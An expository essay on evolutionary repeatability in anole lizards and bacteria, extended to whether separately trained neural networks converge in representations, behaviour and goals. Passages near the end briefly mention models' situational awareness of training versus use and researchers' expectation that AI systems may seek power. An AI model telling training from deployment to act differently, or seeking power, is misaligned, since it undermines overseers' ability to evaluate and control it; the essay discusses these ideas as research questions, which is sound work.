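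Some or all of the change in hindleg length might have come from the surfaces the lizards grew up on, without any evolution. A later laboratory experiment confirmed that brown anoles raised on broad surfaces develop longer hindlegs than those raised on narrow ones.

In September 2004, the storm surge from Hurricane Frances submerged a group of islets near Great Abaco and killed all their lizards, which made a better experiment possible. The following May, Jason Kolbe, Losos and three colleagues put one male and one female on each of seven islets, drawing the pairs at random from Iron Cay, a larger island nearby. The vegetation on Iron Cay averaged 384 cm in height and 11.1 cm in thickness. On the islets, the averages ranged from 62 to 107 cm in height and from 1.6 to 5.4 cm in thickness.

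The team wanted to compare selection with the founder effect, a lasting difference caused by the chance make-up of a population's first few members. Legs should get shorter on all seven islets if selection dominated, but longer on some and shorter on others if founder effects did. If a coin toss decided the direction of change on each islet, all seven would move in the predicted direction only once in 128 tries.

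The founder effect appeared at once. In theory, a population started by N unrelated individuals keeps on average this share of the source's heterozygosity, a measure of genetic variation:

H₁ / H₀ = 1 − 1/(2N)

With two founders, the expected loss is 25%, and the measured loss a year after the introduction averaged 23%. The lizards' leg length also differed between islets, and the differences were unrelated to the thickness of the perches the lizards used.

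Selection then shortened hindlegs relative to body size on all seven islets. Between 2006 and 2009, the average decrease was 6.5% in males and 4.0% in females, about five times the decrease on the nearby islands used for comparison. Yet the ranking of the islets by leg length barely changed, and neither vegetation nor perch thickness explained the remaining differences between them. The founders' effect on leg length was still visible after four years.

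The objection that upbringing explains the shorter legs is weaker here than it was in 1997. If upbringing were the cause, legs should have shortened in the first generation born on the islets, but they did not. Legs also kept getting shorter while the lizards' perches stayed equally thick, and the changes were three to five times larger than those in the laboratory, where the perches differed much more. The case would be stronger still if the team had raised offspring from all the islets under the same conditions.

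The evidence that founder effects persisted is weaker. The correlation between leg length in 2006 and 2009 rests on seven populations and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). Each pair also founded only one population, so a founder effect is hard to distinguish from some other lasting peculiarity of an islet, such as its food supply. Travisano's maltose experiment could separate history from chance because three populations descended from each clone. Four years is also a short time for lizards to evolve. Kolbe and colleagues expected that selection might eventually erase the differences, but they were not certain, because the islets differ so little in vegetation.

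### Where the match breaks down

As the table shows, Jamaica has no grass-bush anoles, and neither Jamaica nor Puerto Rico has trunk anoles. Twenty-one species have no counterpart on the other islands, including a Cuban anole that lives beside streams and swims, and a Hispaniolan one that lives in leaf litter. All but one of these 21 live on Cuba or Hispaniola, the two largest islands. Mahler and colleagues similarly conclude that the available area affects whether lineages reach new adaptive peaks.

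An anole type that seems unique to one island can turn out to have a match on another. Cuba has a group of large, slow, chameleon-like anoles that eat snails, and in his 2013 post Losos used them as a leading example of a type without a counterpart. Three years later, in *Discovery of a giant chameleon-like lizard (Anolis) on Hispaniola*, Mahler, Lambert and colleagues (2016) described a similar species from a threatened strip of forest near the border between Haiti and the Dominican Republic.

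The evidence for repeated evolution is more mixed on the mainland. More than half of all anole species live in Central and South America, and they belong to two groups. One has been there since the genus began, and the other descends from an island anole that reached Central America about 35 million years ago. Patton and colleagues found that this second group had come to resemble the older mainland group more than it resembled its island ancestors, which suggests that the environment mattered more than recent ancestry. But the two groups' similar bodies are not adapted to habitat in the same way. The number of toe-pad scales increases with perch height in one group and decreases in the other.

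Island ecomorphs have some mainland equivalents. Anole Annals (2021) describes a study in which Jonathan Huie examined 347 museum specimens from 205 species and found mainland anoles occupying the same parts of the habitat as the island ones. Unlike the Greater Antilles, however, the mainland does not have a matching set of types in each region.

The ancestors of all these lizards were also anoles, with much the same body plan and toe pads. Dolph Schluter, an evolutionary biologist at the University of British Columbia, told Yong that the 2013 study was among the best evidence that evolution repeats itself, "at least when beginning with similar ancestral material". Comparing anoles can't show what would have evolved if a different kind of animal, such as a frog or a beetle, had reached Jamaica's trees first.

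### Similar bodies, partly different genes

In the LTEE, populations with similar fitness often had mutations in the same genes but rarely the same mutations. The first broad search in anoles found even less repetition. *Phenotypic Convergence Is Not Mirrored at the Protein Level* (Corbett-Detig, Russell and colleagues, 2020) compared 11,747 genes in twelve species, with one trunk-crown, one trunk-ground and one twig anole from each island's lineage. It found that species of the same ecomorph did not share more identical protein changes than sets of species from different ecomorphs. Nor did species of the same ecomorph have an excess of unusually fast-evolving proteins in common.

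Corbett-Detig and colleagues think the most likely reason is that many different genetic changes can produce the same body. Leg length, like human height, probably depends on many genes, each with a small effect. However, the study covered only proteins, so it could have missed changes in when and where genes are active, which matter a lot in limb growth. The sample was also small, with four species per ecomorph.

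A doctoral project that Losos supervised, completed in March 2026, sequenced the genomes of nearly all 435 anole species and found that selection had favored changes in the same genes in separate radiations more often than expected. Some genes that regulate limb development showed patterns of selection linked to particular ecomorphs, and separate lineages had acquired the same changes in a protein that helps control how vertebrate bodies form. Anole convergence therefore seems to have some common genetic basis, though many of the genetic routes probably differ.

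Cities allow the same comparison over decades instead of millions of years. In the crested anole of Puerto Rico, *Anolis cristatellus*, city lizards have longer legs and larger toe pads than forest lizards. *Life in the City: Parallel Urban Adaptation from Phenotype to Genotype in Anolis Lizards* (Winchell and colleagues, 2023) reports on three pairs of city and forest populations, with many genes associated with these traits and signs of selection on some of the same genes in different cities.

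*Urban Life Shapes Genetic Diversity in the Green Anole, Anolis carolinensis* (Bourgeois, Lailvaux and Boissinot, 2025) then looked for those signs in a different species, using 87 lizards from a New Orleans park. The two species separated 35 to 40 million years ago. One region of chromosome 1 stood out in both, but the evidence for convergence in individual genes was limited. Two species are too few to establish a trend, but if shared ancestry makes convergence easier, we would expect this pattern of more genetic repetition within a species than between distant ones.

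### The argument of *Improbable Destinies*

In *Improbable Destinies* (2017), a book for general readers, Losos discusses the lizards, the microbes and Gould's thought experiment together. He agrees with Conway Morris that convergence is common and mainly caused by natural selection. But he argues that convergence happens mostly among close relatives and is too unreliable to make any particular outcome inevitable.

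Relatives begin with similar bodies, genes and ways of developing, so the easiest solution to a problem is likely to be the same for each of them. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes began with very different bodies and evolved different tools for digging out grubs. The striped possum of New Guinea and Australia, another mammal with hands, uses a long finger, like the aye-aye. The woodpecker finch of the Galápagos has a beak but lacks a woodpecker's long tongue, and it uses a twig or a cactus spine instead.

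Ord (2012) notes that if history strongly limits what evolution can do, convergence should become less likely as species become more distantly related. Consistent with this, Losos concluded in 2010 that whole radiations rarely produce matching sets of species, and that those that do usually involve close relatives living on islands or in lakes in the same region. But close relatives often live in similar places, so either their relatedness or their surroundings could explain why they converge.

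Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, counts similar features that evolve independently in close relatives as convergence, while some biologists classify them separately as parallel evolution. Their narrower definition of convergence would exclude much of the best evidence for repeatability, including most of the anole work.

Conway Morris's long lists of convergences have a different problem, which is a missing denominator. To estimate how often evolution converges, one would need

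share that converged = lineages that evolved the feature / lineages that faced the same conditions

The lists include only the cases where convergence happened. A feature that evolved independently 40 times would be close to inevitable if 50 lineages had faced the right conditions, but rare if 5,000 had. Nobody has counted the lineages that failed to converge, and it isn't obvious how anyone could, because biologists notice an adaptation much more easily than the absence of one. The Greater Antilles are valuable partly because they allow a rough estimate of how often convergence failed. There are only four large islands, and researchers have measured most of their anoles, including those without a match on another island.

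Losos also cites evolutionary one-offs as evidence against inevitability. The platypus is an egg-laying mammal with a bill that senses electric fields, and the males have venomous spurs. Streams full of small prey exist all over the world, but nothing much like a platypus has evolved in them elsewhere. New Zealand is a larger example. Before people arrived, its only land mammals were bats, apart from a few very ancient fossils, and birds filled many of the roles that mammals have elsewhere. These birds included giant moa, kiwi that probe the soil at night and a flightless parrot, but none closely resembled a deer or a badger. Losos and Ricklefs (2009) observe that isolated islands often have animals and plants unlike those anywhere else.

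Losos applies the same reasoning to humans. Our lineage evolved only once, in one part of the world, after a long series of events that could have gone differently. Monkeys in South America and lemurs in Madagascar evolved separately for tens of millions of years without producing anything like humans. He concludes that humans were not inevitable. A single occurrence can't show how unlikely an event was, so his argument is stronger as a reply to the claim that humans were inevitable than as proof that they were improbable.

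Evidence from one-offs also has a weakness, because whether something is unique depends on how finely we describe it. No other animal looks like a platypus, but several fish and at least one dolphin can also sense electric fields. The Cuban chameleon-like anoles counted as a one-off until researchers found a similar species on Hispaniola.

Gould disputed that the lizards tested his idea. According to Losos, he replied that he had been writing about deep time and the origin of animal body plans, and that the anoles were too recent and too constrained an example. Kevin de Queiroz, a co-author of the 1998 study, made a related criticism in a comment on Losos's 2013 post. He thought Gould would have denied that the same species would evolve again, but not necessarily that the same ecomorphs would, just as Gould did not deny that broad categories such as multicellular organisms might recur. Mahler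 answered that *Wonderful Life* also applies contingency to much later events, including the history of mammals and predatory birds during the period when anoles were diversifying. Mahler seems to be right about the scope of Gould's claim, but de Queiroz's point still applies to the lizards, which are good evidence that evolution can repeat a type of lizard, a much weaker claim than that it would repeat a particular species.

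## What this implies for claims that trained models converge

Some AI researchers make a claim about neural networks that resembles Conway Morris's claim about life. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a body of data. The claim is that separately trained networks end up with much the same internal structure. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

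1. Separately trained models face similar pressures, because their data come from the same world.
2. Under these pressures, they come to share internal structures.
3. Future models will face the same pressures.
4. So future models will share these structures too.

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues conjectured that similar features and circuits form in different networks, an early version of the claim that they called universality. The best-known version is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, with similar lists for inputs it treats as similar. Huh and colleagues argue that as models improve, their representations approach a common statistical model of reality, even if one model is trained only on images and another only on text.

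They suggest several reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better able to find the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also work through an idealized case, in which a network learns which observations tend to occur together. For this purpose, the best representation makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

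log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If every event had exactly one image and one caption, these probabilities would be the same for images as for captions, and both networks would learn the same similarities. But real images and captions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey a belief in free speech.

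Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image-caption pair, they listed the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or about 1.6 shared pairs out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared pairs. The researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

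### How much do the representations agree?

Two 2026 studies argue that this evidence supports a narrower claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. If each representation contains d numbers and the test uses n inputs, the chance score on these measures grows roughly as d/n. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck.

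Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of images and captions many times and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. The correction reduced the correlation between the language models' ability and a common measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

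Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match in detail. For a picture of a car, a set of 1,024 images may contain only one other car, so both models pick it. With millions to choose from, a vision model might pick cars in the same pose, while a language model picks captions about the same make. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, held up as the set grew, and so did agreement between images and text if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. They take this to mean that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

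Both criticisms are disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the correction for picking the best layers can itself remove a trend, so overall convergence remains an open question. They also attribute the fall on larger sets at least partly to the measure, because ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a denser set. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that comparisons of local with overall similarity often change the kind of structure measured as well as its scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on what the common representation would be. Agreement between models on broad categories seems well supported, but so far the claim that all good models are heading for one detailed representation does not.

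### The case for path dependence

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have also argued for something closer to Gould's view. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. It could arise because features a model learns early remove the pressure to learn alternatives, or because some features need several parts that are useless on their own, much as using citrate in the LTEE required several mutations. Path dependence would be weaker if a late reorganization wiped out early structures or if the data left only one good solution.

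If training is strongly path-dependent, developers would learn more about the finished model from a safety check halfway through, and an early correction would be more likely to last. But small differences between two companies' methods could produce models that behave very differently. Hebbar and Hubinger remain mostly agnostic about how path-dependent training is. As evidence against path dependence, a commenter on their post noted that induction heads, components that help a language model continue repeated patterns, form at around the same point in training across a range of models. Another comment suggested that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others aren't, which seems more plausible than a single answer.

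*Contingency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a feature can be both convergent and contingent. Trees evolved many times, but only among plants with tissue for carrying water, and that tissue apparently evolved once. The essay suggests asking what earlier feature each convergent feature depends on. For example, situational awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is in training or in use and to reason about itself, might arise readily only in systems that learn from the results of their own actions. The essay offers this as a preliminary guess, without experimental support. Still, the tree example exposes a gap in the argument from convergence. Today's models might share a structure because they share some earlier feature that future models might lack.

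### The same recipe with different seeds

Training is much easier to rerun than evolution. The closest match to a parallel replay is to train the same model several times with different seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 such runs, ten seeds for each of five sizes of language model. Accuracy was consistent in all but two runs, both at the largest size, 410 million weights.

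The models agreed less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The models' agreement, corrected for chance, settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a score of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%. These are small models that get many questions wrong, so stronger ones might agree more. Like the LTEE populations, the models were more alike in overall performance than in the details.

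Some abilities appear with only some random seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, the correct one based on sentence structure and a cruder one based on word order. On test sentences where the rules give different answers, a model that follows the correct rule scores 100% and one that follows the word-order rule scores 0%. Most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, without fully learning either rule.

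In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues reset the last layer of a language model with about 500 million weights and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with 10% exam questions. Some runs scored close to zero because they never learned the answer format, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model three times as large learned the format every time. Greater size made this outcome more reliable, as Huh and colleagues would predict, but in the grammar task it split the models between two rules. A developer watching only the ordinary training error would have missed the split in exam performance.

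An older experiment is even closer to the LTEE, because all its models began from one trained ancestor. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. On the usual test, all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also tested whether the models would wrongly infer "the lawyer visited the doctor" from "the doctor visited the lawyer". On such examples, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The LTEE populations likewise matched on glucose but varied on other foods. In both cases, training or selection acted on one kind of performance and left another free to vary.

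This is why one training run can't show how often a trait arises. If a trait arises in a fraction p of runs, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A trait that arises in 10% of runs would be absent from a single run 90% of the time and from all of ten runs 35% of the time. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Seeing a trait in a single run does not show that it is common either, since a trait that arises in 5% of runs would appear there one time in twenty. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers usually plot only one run at each size, because repeating large runs costs too much. The frequency of a trait is therefore hardest to measure in the largest models.

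### Restarting from checkpoints and changing the past

An analytic replay of training restarts from checkpoints, saved copies of a partly trained model. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) studied whether copies of a network end up in the same region of weight space when they are trained on the data in different random orders. They mixed the weights of two finished copies in varying proportions. A sharp rise in error for the mixtures means the copies are in different regions. For standard vision models, copies made after an early point in training ended up in the same region.

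Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made the test more exact by keeping all later randomness identical and changing one copy slightly at a chosen moment. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different regions, but the same change later was not, so much of the outcome in these networks was settled near the start. In Ara−3, by contrast, replays from later samples produced citrate users more often, so history was still changing the odds after 20,000 generations.

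Copies in different regions may still behave alike, and Kwok and colleagues trained theirs to similar accuracy. To find out when an ability becomes likely, someone would have to restart runs like those of Zhao and colleagues from checkpoints and count how many gain the ability. PolyPythias offers a hint, because the weights of its two unusual runs diverged from the others long before their scores dropped. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

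The historical difference experiment has the weakest counterpart. A good version would pretrain several models on different general data, make several copies of each, and fine-tune all the copies on the same task. This would have the two layers of replication that let Travisano separate history from chance. The nearest published test seems to be Kwok and colleagues' comparison of language models after different amounts of pretraining. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, yet more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. The past clearly mattered, but this test measures how easily copies of one model drift apart, which in Travisano's terms is chance. It doesn't show whether models with different pasts would become alike.

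There is some reason to expect the effects of earlier training to persist. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post cited "ossification", in which pretraining leaves a network less able to adapt to new data.

### Are trained models close relatives?

Losos argued that convergence is most common among close relatives, and trained models are close relatives in several ways. Most large language models use the transformer architecture and learn from overlapping collections of web text. Some also learn from text that other models wrote. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences and the available hardware may have contributed to the convergence they describe. If the field settled on its methods partly by accident, the effects carry over to every later model, much like a founder effect.

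This makes independent cases harder to count. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of models, but the language models came from only three families, and one of these, OpenLLaMA, is a public reproduction of another, LLaMA. Like Cuba's 14 trunk-ground anoles, the 204 pairs can't be counted as independent cases. Published examples of similar networks also share a problem with Conway Morris's lists, which omit the cases that did not converge. Researchers can avoid this by measuring a whole set of models, as Huh and colleagues did with 78 vision models.

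Comparing vision models with language models is a better test, because their training data differ much more. Koepke and colleagues found only weak agreement in detail between the two kinds, while models of the same kind still agreed. That fits Losos's pattern, but images and text also carry different information, so relatedness may not be the whole explanation.

Similarity among related models is weak evidence about a mind built on different principles or trained on very different experience. It is better evidence about next year's models if developers keep using much the same data and methods.

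### How gradient descent differs from evolution

Gradient descent, the standard training method, differs from evolution in a way that favors repetition. At each step, the computer works out how the error L would change if each weight w changed slightly, then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

new w = w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η is the step size. If a small adjustment would help, the calculation finds it in every run. Training does not depend on a rare mutation, such as the one that let a potentiated cell use citrate, and it does not lose a useful change by chance, as the LTEE does when a new mutant is left out of the daily transfer.

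But the calculation covers only small changes from the current weights. If a feature needs several parts and none of them helps alone, training doesn't push the weights toward it, much as selection doesn't move a population off a low fitness peak. Selection in an LTEE flask also acts on many variants at once in a whole population of cells, whereas a training run usually follows one set of weights. Kwok and colleagues' copies diverged after one small change, even though all later randomness was identical. Gradient descent probably makes training more repeatable than evolution where the route to a solution is smooth, but it can amplify early differences where those lead to separate solutions.

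### Similar representations, different goals

Even if representations did converge, goals might not, because a representation captures what a model distinguishes in its input, not what the model does with that information. Suppose two models have the same representation h(x) of every option x. One picks the option with the highest value of w · h(x), a weighted sum of the numbers in h(x), and the other picks the option with the lowest. The models would make opposite choices, even though any similarity score that compares only h(x) would be perfect.

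The pressures that Huh and colleagues describe apply mainly to a model's picture of the world. An accurate picture helps with almost any goal, so pressure towards accuracy does little to narrow down what a model's goals are. Some alignment researchers expect many AI systems to seek power because power is useful for many goals. Similarity scores are not evidence for or against that separate argument.

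Training on behavior puts pressure on goals, but the training examples may fit several of them, just as Zhao and colleagues' sentences fitted two grammar rules. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models began with the same pretrained representations and still generalized differently. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite work in which networks behave alike although their representations differ. To find out whether separately trained models share a goal, researchers would need to train with several seeds and test the models in situations where the possible goals lead to different actions.
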